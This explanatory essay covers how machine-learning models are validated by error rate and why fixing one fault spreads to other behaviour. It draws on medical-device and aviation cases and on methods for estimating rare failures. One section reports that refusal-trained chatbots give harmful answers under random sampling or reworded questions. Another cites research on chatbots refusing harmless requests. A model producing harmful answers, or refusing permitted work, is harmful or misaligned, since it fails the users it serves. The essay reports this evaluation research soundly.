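# Validating AI models by error rate, and the difficulty of fixing one fault without side effects

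## What changes when software is learned rather than written

Validation means showing that software is fit for its intended use. For a conventional program, developers compare what the program does with a written description of what it should do, and remove the differences. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from examples rather than written instructions, and most such models have no full description to compare against. Developers therefore measure how often the model is wrong on a sample of inputs, and release it when the error rate is low enough. Faults are also harder to fix. A programmer can usually trace a defect to the line that causes it, but a developer whose model misreads one kind of photograph has only a very long list of numbers, many of which also help the model read other photographs correctly.

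### Written programs

*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical-device software, defines a specification as "a document that states requirements". A small specification for a ticket machine might require it to charge half fare to passengers under twelve. If the programmer typed "twelve or under" instead, the machine would violate its specification by charging twelve-year-olds half fare. Anyone who reads the code can find the faulty line, and correcting it changes the fare only for twelve-year-olds.

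A strict zero-defect standard requires developers to remove every known defect before release. *AI Is Not Software*, an essay on a discussion forum, gives the simplest version, in which a program that fails a single unit test (a check of one small part against an expected answer) is incorrect and should be fixed. Commercial practice is laxer, and companies routinely ship products with known bugs because, as the blog post *Why software has bugs* argues, bug-free code is possible but expensive.

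After fixing a defect, a programmer reruns the old tests to check for side effects. A side effect is any change in behaviour beyond the intended fix, and a regression is a side effect that breaks something that worked before. According to RegDesk, a regulatory-information company, the FDA defines regression testing as rerunning test cases that a program previously passed and comparing the results. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those (79%), a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. In a section of its guidance that ComplianceOnline reprints, the FDA warns that a small local change can affect the whole system, and asks developers to retest the unchanged parts that the change could affect.

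Fixes to written software can also have side effects, but people can read its structure. Before choosing which tests to rerun, an engineer can search the source code and the specification for whatever depends on the altered line. That search is much harder with a trained model.

### Trained models

Most current models are neural networks. Islam, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks*, describe one as layers of nodes joined by weighted connections. Training uses examples, called training data, to adjust the weights and minimise the gap between the network's outputs and the expected ones. A formula called the loss function measures this gap. To train a network to recognise pedestrians, for example, the developer supplies pictures with the pedestrians marked instead of writing down what a pedestrian looks like. The training procedure then adjusts the weights until the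 average loss is low. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples.

A model can do well on its training data partly by memorising it, so developers score it on a separate test set kept out of training, as O'Reilly's *The machine learning paradox* explains. The model's error rate is the share of inputs it gets wrong. This figure means little unless readers know what conditions the inputs came from. For example, a detector tested only on daytime streets has no known error rate at night. An acceptance criterion sets how low the error rate must be before release, and with what statistical confidence. Confirming a very low rate can take a very large number of test inputs.

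An error rate measures how often a model gives a wrong output, but not whether the mistakes have anything in common. A model has a fault when it repeatedly goes wrong on an identifiable kind of input. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine learning, gives the example of a train's obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate but consistently fails to detect people in wheelchairs. If one input in ten thousand shows a wheelchair user, a detector that misses all of them and gets everything else right is still right 99.99% of the time. Training does little to correct such a fault, because rare cases add little to the average error.

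Random testing can also miss faults. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2019) describes agents that matched people on average at navigating simulated 3D mazes. A deliberate search for bad cases found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed completely. Random sampling had almost never produced such mazes.

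Kohli and colleagues try to apply the programmer's definition of a bug, behaviour inconsistent with the specification, to models. This works for properties that somebody can write down, such as the requirement that noise too faint to see must not change a model's classification of a picture from sloth to race car. But they concede that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. For recognising pedestrians, it may be impossible. No document lists which arrangements of pixels are people, and somebody who had such a list could write the program directly.

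### Bugs in the code and faults in the model

A neural network also has ordinary code around it, which loads the data, builds the network and runs the training, and that code has ordinary bugs. Islam and colleagues collected 667 repairs to such code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and GitHub, where developers publish their work. One repair adds a single line to reshape an image that the program was passing to the network in the wrong shape. Of 100 randomly chosen fixes from Stack Overflow, 29 introduced at least one new bug. Error messages were also a poor guide, since of 50 crashes, 11 produced no message and another 20 produced one that did not match the eventual fix. Still, each of these bugs is in a particular place in the code, and a programmer who finds it can correct it there, as in the ticket machine.

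A model can learn a fault even when every line of its code is correct. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed four academic researchers who maintain neural networks. One had a model that was especially inaccurate on names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, so the researcher found additional datasets with many such names and retrained it. This is sensible, but unlike correcting a line of code, retraining may change any of the model's weights, and the researcher has to measure again to see the effect. The interviewees' tools tended to reveal that something was wrong without showing why. Zohra and Johnson call their findings preliminary, and four interviews are a small sample.

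*Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, another forum essay, goes further. It argues that a developer who has retrained a misbehaving chatbot knows only that the behaviour is gone for the prompts somebody tested, and that an untested prompt may bring it back. The essay, which admits to sweeping statements, overstates how steadily patient work reduces bugs in ordinary software, since the recall figures above show how often changes introduce new ones. Its point about models seems right, though. Without a full specification or a way to check every input, a developer can show that a fault has become rarer but can seldom show that it is gone.

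### Why a change to the weights spreads

The smallest model that shows the problem has two weights. It takes two numbers, x = (x₁, x₂), and its output is f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With weights w = (1, 1), the output is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 2 at (1, 1).

Suppose the output at (1, 0) should be 0 and the outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 1) are right. Only w₁ affects the output at (1, 0), so w₁ has to become 0. That fixes the mistake but lowers the output at (1, 1) from 2 to 1. Raising w₂ from 1 to 2 restores that output but also raises the output at (0, 1) from 1 to 2.

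| Input | Wanted | w = (1, 1) | w = (0, 1) | w = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No choice of weights can produce all three correct outputs. The input (1, 1) is the sum of the other two inputs, so its output is always the sum of theirs. If those outputs are 0 and 1, the output for (1, 1) must be 1, not 2.

In a real network the weights interact in more complicated ways, but small changes spread by the same mechanism. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, worked out by how much. Write ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output at x, the list that gives, for every weight, how fast the output at x changes as that weight changes. To raise the output at x by a small amount ε, move the weights by ε∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖². The output at any other input x′ then changes by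 approximately

ε × (∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The product in the numerator is the overlap of the two gradients, calculated by multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. It is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. When it is zero, a small change to the output at x doesn't affect the output at x′. In the two-weight model the gradient at x is x itself, so the table is easy to check. The overlap of (1, 0) with (1, 1) is 1, and lowering the output at (1, 0) by 1 lowers the output at (1, 1) by 1. The overlap of (1, 0) with (0, 1) is 0, so the same change doesn't affect the output at (0, 1). The influence need not be equal in both directions. Lowering the output at (1, 1) by 1 by the same method lowers the output at (1, 0) by only a half, because the change is split between two weights.

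Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves the weights along the same gradient by an amount that depends on the step size and on how wrong the output at x is. One training step on x therefore changes the output at x′ in proportion to the overlap. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, applies this idea to fine-tuning language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ren splits one example's influence on another into the similarity of the two, the gap between prediction and target, and a normalising factor. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about chatbots that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token of an answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. The overlap can also change during training, though it may not change much in practice. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables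 MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that earlier work by Ren and Sutherland found that one input's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during language model fine-tuning.

The overlap between two inputs that causes side effects also lets a network learn from examples. Charpiat and colleagues show that in a plain network, this overlap is a weighted sum over the internal units that both inputs activate. Because of it, a correction on one picture of a child at a crossing carries over to pictures that the model has never processed. A network without overlap would have no side effects, but it would learn nothing beyond its training examples. In one experiment, Charpiat's team trained a network to align satellite images with maps of buildings, using maps that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realignment, the median error had fallen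 from 18 pixels to 3.5, apparently because the errors in similar examples averaged out.

Real models have far more than two weights, which can make it possible to fix one output without changing the others. Suppose each input has a third number, so that the three inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and w = (1, 1, 0). The outputs are still 1, 1 and 2. Changing w to (0, 1, 1) gives 0, 1 and 2, as wanted. In general, if a model has more weights than outputs that must stay the same, its weights can move in some directions without changing those outputs, though for a network this holds only approximately and for small moves. Such a move can correct the faulty output as long as the gradient at the faulty input is not a linear combination of the gradients at the inputs whose outputs must stay the same. With two weights it was, which is why no repair worked.

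But the output for (0, 0, 1), an input that nobody put on the list, has changed from 0 to 1. Adding weights does not prevent this, because any change to the weights in a model of this kind alters the output on some inputs, and the developer's list protects only the inputs on it. Researchers use the term "locality" for how far a repair leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and they can measure it only on inputs that somebody thought to test.

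### Where a patch can go

A patch is any change meant to remove one fault, and it need not change the model's weights. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, distinguish four places to make one: the training data, the model, the surrounding system and the requirements. They tried all four on a simulated car that brakes when a neural network detects a pedestrian. The fault was that the original network consistently missed children.

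Changes to the model had mixed results. A larger version of the detector raised the standard accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55 but took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62, and at short distances the car braked too late. Adjusting the architecture and the decision thresholds reduced the number of missed children but increased needless braking. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians worked better, cutting collisions in the previously failing scenes from 100% to zero in normal weather. Fine-tuning on 50 examples of failures achieved almost nothing.

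For the system patch, Bennaceur and colleagues left the weights alone and made the car start braking when the network's confidence reached 30% and brake fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell to 2 in 25 runs. Finally, they rewrote the requirements to set explicit limits on the visibility in which the car must work and on its delay. This kind of patch changes which outputs count as mistakes without correcting any of them. All the tests took place in a simulator, and 25 runs are far too few to establish a low collision rate.

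Patches to the data and patches that retrain the model both change the weights, so gradient overlap applies to both. A patch to the surrounding system avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged, but it can also affect cases it wasn't meant for. A car that brakes at 30% confidence will also brake for a shadow that scores 30%. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. These instructions are present in every conversation, including those that didn't need fixing.

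### Is testing enough?

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester, thinks it would be professionally irresponsible to use current neural networks in any serious application. Boiten's article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, bases this argument on compositionality. Engineers can manage a large program because they can understand the whole from its parts and how they fit together. They verify each part separately and then rely on it. A neural network has no such parts, because nothing inside it corresponds meaningfully to a piece of the task.

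That leaves testing the whole system, which Boiten finds inadequate. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so one right answer shows only that the model can answer correctly, not that it usually will. Because the entire network takes part in every computation, testers also have no meaningful measure of how much of it their tests have covered. Boiten further argues that fixes through retraining are not localised and that regression testing is impossible, so new errors are "likely, but not easily discoverable".

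Gradient overlap partly supports the claim about localisation. A patch does spread, but how far depends on overlaps that may be large or close to zero, and the theory gives no typical value. The claim about regression testing is too strong. A developer can rerun the old test inputs on the new model and count the negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. But the developer cannot read the code beforehand to see which behaviour the change could affect, so a clean rerun is good evidence about inputs like those in the test and weak evidence about the rest. Boiten's point about coverage supports this narrower claim, which is still serious.

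Engineers who build with these models tend to start by asking how much error they will tolerate and how much they will pay to get down to that level. According to O'Reilly, these are the questions to ask because machine learning cannot be perfect. Reducing one kind of error can also increase another. A missile-warning system that always announces an attack never misses one, but its false alarms make it useless.

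*Planning for Mistakes* describes how to design around the errors that remain in a model. Its running example is a driverless light railway like London's Docklands line. Such trains usually run on fenced-off track, platform doors open only when a train is in the station, and pressure sensors keep the train's doors from trapping anyone, even if a camera model fails. A separate safety controller can also monitor the effects of a model's decisions. If a gyroscope registers that the train is leaning dangerously in a curve, the controller brakes without having to check how the model chose the speed. According to the chapter, mistakes should not be treated as independent random events. If they were independent, two models that are each wrong on 1% of inputs would both be wrong on one input in 10,000. But models with the same training data tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure could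 be close to one in 100.

The two positions are closer than they look. Boiten accepts neural networks for weather prediction, where nobody expected certainty, and as components in a limited role where the larger system can reliably detect and manage their wrong outputs. The disagreement is about how many real uses meet that last condition. *Planning for Mistakes* concedes that detecting a wrong prediction directly is usually hard, since anyone who could do it might not need the model. On a railway, fences and pressure sensors get around this difficulty, but it is much less obvious what could do the same for a car on a public street or a chatbot that takes questions on any subject.

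## Approving an eye-screening device and an aircraft component: how much testing shows a low error rate

An acceptance criterion that permits a lower error rate takes far more testing to meet. In 2018 the FDA authorised an eye-screening system based on a trial with usable results from 819 patients. Civil aviation rules require the most severe failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no practical amount of testing can confirm a rate that low.

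### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. IDx-DR, from the company IDx, analyses two photographs of each eye and reports whether the patient has more than a mild form of the disease, without a clinician having to read the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

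A screening test can miss a sick patient or wrongly flag a healthy one, and a single error rate would not distinguish between these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A device that flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. With input from the FDA, the researchers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity before the trial began.

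Between January and July 2017, the investigators enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary-care practices. Partway through, they began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar, because sensitivity can be measured only on people who have retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the device after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote to provide the right answers. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the data were final.

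| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Device flagged the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Device cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The raw sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4%, and the raw specificity was 556/621, or 89.5%. The statistical model the researchers chose in advance gave estimates of 87.2% and 90.7%. Among 1,000 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 85% means 150 missed cases, and 87.2% means 128. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true number of missed cases per 1,000 could plausibly be between 88 and 182.

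Abràmoff and colleagues set out to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which is easier than ruling out one below the 85% threshold. They used 85% as the assumed true sensitivity when they calculated how many patients to enrol. The bottom of the confidence interval is well above 75% but below 85%, so the trial is strong evidence that the device misses fewer than 250 cases in 1,000, but only moderate evidence that it misses fewer than 150. With an observed sensitivity of 87.2%, the researchers would have needed roughly 890 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to put the whole interval above 85%.

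The table excludes some of the 892 participants who completed the procedures. Forty had no complete grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the device had been wrong about all 40, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above 75%. The device reported that the photographs of another 33 were too poor to judge, and 10 of these people had the disease. According to its instructions, clinics should retest such patients at once or refer them to a specialist, so they should not go home believing that their eyes are healthy.

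IDx-DR missed one sick patient in eight, which falls short of a zero-defect standard but compares well with the alternatives. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists detected 33% to 73% of cases when they examined the eye directly. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR also flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, so the patients it missed were mostly those who needed treatment less urgently.

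The trial also shows how much an error rate depends on how it is measured. An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, a rate at which it would miss 30 cases per 1,000 instead of 128. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The readers in the trial had pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the device's did, and they could detect swelling that a flat photograph does not show. Newly trained clinic staff also took worse photographs than specialists do, and the researchers enrolled patients as they came instead of choosing from an archive.

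The FDA judged the diagnosis by how often it was right, but it kept its older requirements for the written software around the model. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a regulatory consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, lists the documents that IDx submitted, including a hazard analysis, a requirements specification, test protocols with pass and fail criteria, and a list of unresolved anomalies. The company had to account for known defects in its code one by one.

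### What a clean test record proves

IDx-DR missed 25 cases, enough to estimate its miss rate. When the permitted error rate is much lower, a test may well produce no failures, and the developer needs to know what they can conclude from that result.

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

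(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 inputs, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4,700 tests in total, and if two fail, about 6,300.

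A good model can also fail such a test through bad luck. A model with a true error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. Developers who want to be fairly sure of passing therefore need either a model much better than the criterion or a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent of one another, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one video count as far fewer than 3,000 tests. The tests must come from the conditions in which people will use the model, and somebody must be able to recognise a wrong output.

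### One failure in a billion hours

Under American and European guidance for large airliners, the average probability of a catastrophic failure, one that would normally mean the loss of the aircraft, must be about one in a billion per flight hour or less. By the rule of three, confirming this would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft.

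*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) looks for ways to show such a low failure rate with less testing and finds none. Reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, also need an impractical amount of testing to support a claim at this level. Another method is to have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote. But separately written programs can share mistakes, just as models with the same training data do, and a developer could confirm that joint failures are rare enough only by testing for about as long as a single program would need.

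In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how far a failure-free record can support predictions of future reliability. If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without failure, the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A system with 1,000 failure-free hours thus has a 50% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure, and about one chance in a million of completing a billion. An assessor with good prior reasons for confidence would give better odds, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources of such evidence, including good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts fail. They concluded that combining this evidence with testing raises the dependability an assessor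 can justify, but not to ultrahigh levels.

Conventional avionics avoids the problem by not assigning failure rates to software. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that engineers divide an aircraft's numerical safety targets among its parts but apply them only to hardware. Existing guidelines for airborne software deliberately omit failure probabilities and instead prescribe a development process for finding and correcting errors, which is stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. Engineers also add redundancy so that one broken part does not disable a critical function. This approach is much closer to a zero-defect standard than to an error-rate target. It gives good reasons to trust the software, but it does not show by measurement that the software fails no more than once in a billion hours.

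A learned component does not fit this scheme well, because checking every line of code against its requirements leaves the weights unchecked. In March 2024, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In it, EASA asks for "learning assurance", which extends the controlled development process to the training data and the training itself. According to Pai, EASA also proposes connecting a model's measured performance to the aircraft's numerical safety targets, but does not make clear how to derive one from the other. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing guidelines for machine learning in aircraft, but had not published them when Pai wrote in 2025. Pai expects future rules to require both a strict process and a numerical target for learned components.

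### From a system target to a learned component

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network detects the sign in images from a forward-facing camera. The pilots are supposed to notice the sign anyway, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours, a million times the target rate for catastrophic failures.

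Engineers use a fault tree to divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that would stop the warning from working. After adjusting for an average of two signs per flight, they allow the learned component a probability of at most 2 in 10,000 of missing a sign per taxi operation.

The component receives 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and raises the alert if the network detects the sign in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign only when the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

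P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For p = 0.1 the sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows. It reaches the target at about p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most 10% of images containing a sign. For the size of the test set, Pai uses a general inequality that holds for any distribution of inputs. It gives 26,393 independent images, enough for the measured error rate to fall within 0.012 of the true one with 99.9% probability.

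A miss rate of one image in ten is acceptable for this aircraft component only because the network gets 12 attempts at each sign. But the attempts are not independent, because successive video frames show the same sign in the same light. Suppose glare on one sign in ten made the network miss that sign in all 12 images, and it detected every other sign perfectly. The network would still meet the 10% requirement per image, but the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

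Pai acknowledges that the frames are correlated, and argues that developers may assume independence when setting the requirement but not when verifying it. This is sensible as long as somebody also tests the 2-in-10,000 target directly, on whole approaches to signs. By the rule of three, that takes about 15,000 approaches without a miss, which is expensive but possible. The example also leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

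### What survives a patch

These calculations assume that the model stays the same. IDx locked its software before the trial, and Pai's network always gives the same output for the same image. If a developer fine-tunes the model after 3,000 error-free tests, those results are for weights that are no longer in use.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often present the evidence for a system in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that such an argument traditionally stands until the design changes. For AI systems, fine-tuning or a new use can change the risks. Many companies build on a language model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so their safety case may cover a model their customers no longer use.

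Rerunning the old tests recovers only some of the lost evidence. Suppose a model fails one of 3,000 tests, the developer fine-tunes it on that example, and the new model passes all 3,000. The developer can't then use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because the fine-tuning used the failing test, and passing it afterwards may show only that the model has memorised one answer. The other 2,999 results show that the patch caused no negative flips among those inputs. To claim a new upper bound, the developer needs fresh test inputs that played no part in the repair.

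One way to reuse the old record is to measure how often the two versions disagree. The new model can be wrong where the old one was right only if their outputs differ, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of inputs on which the outputs differ

Measuring how often two versions of a model disagree doesn't require knowing the right answers, so each test takes little work. Suppose the old model passed 3,000 labelled tests, and the two versions then give identical outputs on 3,000 fresh, unlabelled inputs. The first result puts the old model's error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the second does the same for the rate of disagreement. Together they put the new model's error rate below 2 in 1,000 with at least 90% confidence. This method works best for a narrow patch to a model with only a few possible outputs. It doesn't suit a chatbot that rephrases its answers at random,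 because two runs of the same version would differ on almost every input.

A developer can also limit a fix to the inputs that need it. For example, a company could train a second model for photographs from a new camera and use ordinary code to send only those photographs to it. The old model would still handle all other photographs, and its past results on them would still apply, so the company would need to test just the new model and the code that chooses between them. This works only if the code can reliably recognise the affected inputs, which is easy for a camera type and hard for most faults.

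The evidence for later changes to IDx-DR has varied with the type of change. Innolitics reports that, for one update, the company stated that its modifications did not affect clinical performance and referred the FDA to the original trial. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, Innolitics lists a retrospective study on data from that trial, with a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. These are close to the original figures, although two versions with equal rates may miss different patients. A later product uses a handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina, so photographs from the old camera could not show how well it works. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study of that product, with participants enrolled at eight practices in 2023.

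When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it accepted the company's protocol for deciding which algorithm changes were large enough to need a new submission. The agency has since developed this idea into the predetermined change control plan. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve such plans. The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

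Under this guidance, a developer submits the plan together with the device and describes three things:

- the specific modifications that it intends to make
- the protocol for making them, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against stated acceptance criteria and release the update
- the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications might affect one another, and how the protocol keeps the risks under control

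If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. The developer must also collect new evidence for every update under the plan, so the old test results do not automatically carry over here either. The plan suits foreseeable changes, such as retraining on more data or supporting another camera. An unexpected fault is harder to cover, because the developer would have had to describe the repair before knowing about the problem.

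### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, a model can answer the same question harmlessly a thousand times and harmfully the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

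Sampling on this scale is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x, and p(x) the probability that the original does, the estimate from k answers is

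(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts for only a thousandth, because the original is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce even one such failure on average.

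In tests, the method's estimates generally matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also uses another language model to classify answers as harmful or not, so misclassifications become errors in the estimate. The experiments covered single questions, not long conversations.

The estimates also showed that error rates can differ greatly between questions with the same meaning. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One rewording raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues could still predict the highest rates among unseen questions from a sample of others. But the unseen questions came from the same pool of rewordings, which made this easier than predicting rates for the questions real users will ask.

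Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ask whether a patch has made a rare failure rarer. Their main example is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fine-tuned to write safer code for comparing secret tokens such as passwords. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, which can leak information through the time it takes to run. In 2,000 attempts each, the original and the fine-tuned model typically both produce no failures. The rule of three then gives the same upper bound for both, 1.5 in 1,000, so the developer can't tell whether the patch helped. Telling the two rates apart by counting failures takes a few hundred thousand attempts.

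ALE makes the failure common by running the effect of fine-tuning backwards. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others. Write M for the original model and N for the fine-tuned one. For each possible next token u, the method defines

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − a normalising term

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 0 gives the original. Larger values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed, about 12%. The researchers assume that the logarithm of the failure rate plotted against α is a straight line, and extend that line to 0 and −1. They get its slope from the same 124 failures, by calculating how quickly each would become less probable as α falls.

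Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor of five for each unit of α. Over the 5.5 units from 4.5 to −1, it would fall from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000. If the factor were four, the final rate would be about 5.9 in 100,000, more than three times as high.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with independent direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. With about 1,000 labelled attempts and a larger number of unlabelled ones, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The method did worst on longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling could fail more badly there. One of its estimates was about 1% of the direct count when the exaggerated model wrote different kinds of faulty code from the fine-tuned one.

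Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on only one model, with fixed prompts and short programs. ALE also needs the exact token probabilities from before and after the patch, which an outside tester of a commercial chatbot rarely has. It measures only a failure that somebody has already named and can detect automatically. A developer could use it to show that insecure comparisons had become ten times rarer and still not know whether the same fine-tuning had made the model worse at other code.

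## False statements by language models: why the error rate does not reach zero

Language models make false statements far more often than once in 100,000 answers, so developers can easily find examples to count. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A better model or better training data would prevent some of these mistakes, but others are unavoidable for any model that has to give an answer. Some recorded mistakes are actually errors in the marking.

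### Questions the input does not settle

Irreducible error is the part of the error rate that remains even for the best possible model, because the input does not determine the right answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about mobile phones. Suppose that 70% of the people who type this question mean mobiles and 30% mean landlines. The model receives the same words each time, so its best single answer is wrong for 30% of them. In general, if the right answer to input x is y with probability P(y|x), the lowest possible error rate on x is

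1 − max P(y|x), taking the maximum over all answers y

The irreducible error rate is the average of this quantity over all inputs.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, describes a model that has to give a pet's birthday from a photo of the animal. If pets' birthdays are spread evenly over the year, any guess has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, however large the model is.

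Error that cannot be reduced for one input may disappear when the model gets more information. A chatbot can ask which kind of phone the user means, and a web search can supply a fact that the training data lacked. But some birthdays are not recorded anywhere a model can search, and OpenAI expects that some real questions will remain unanswerable no matter how well a model can search and reason.

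Other mistakes come from a weak model, and a better one removes them. In ten trials, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered "2" or "3", although the word was in the question. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

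### Why accurate training text still leads to errors

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Developers then refine the base model in post-training, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues show that, for some kinds of fact, pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. They show this by comparing the task of generating statements with the task of judging them.

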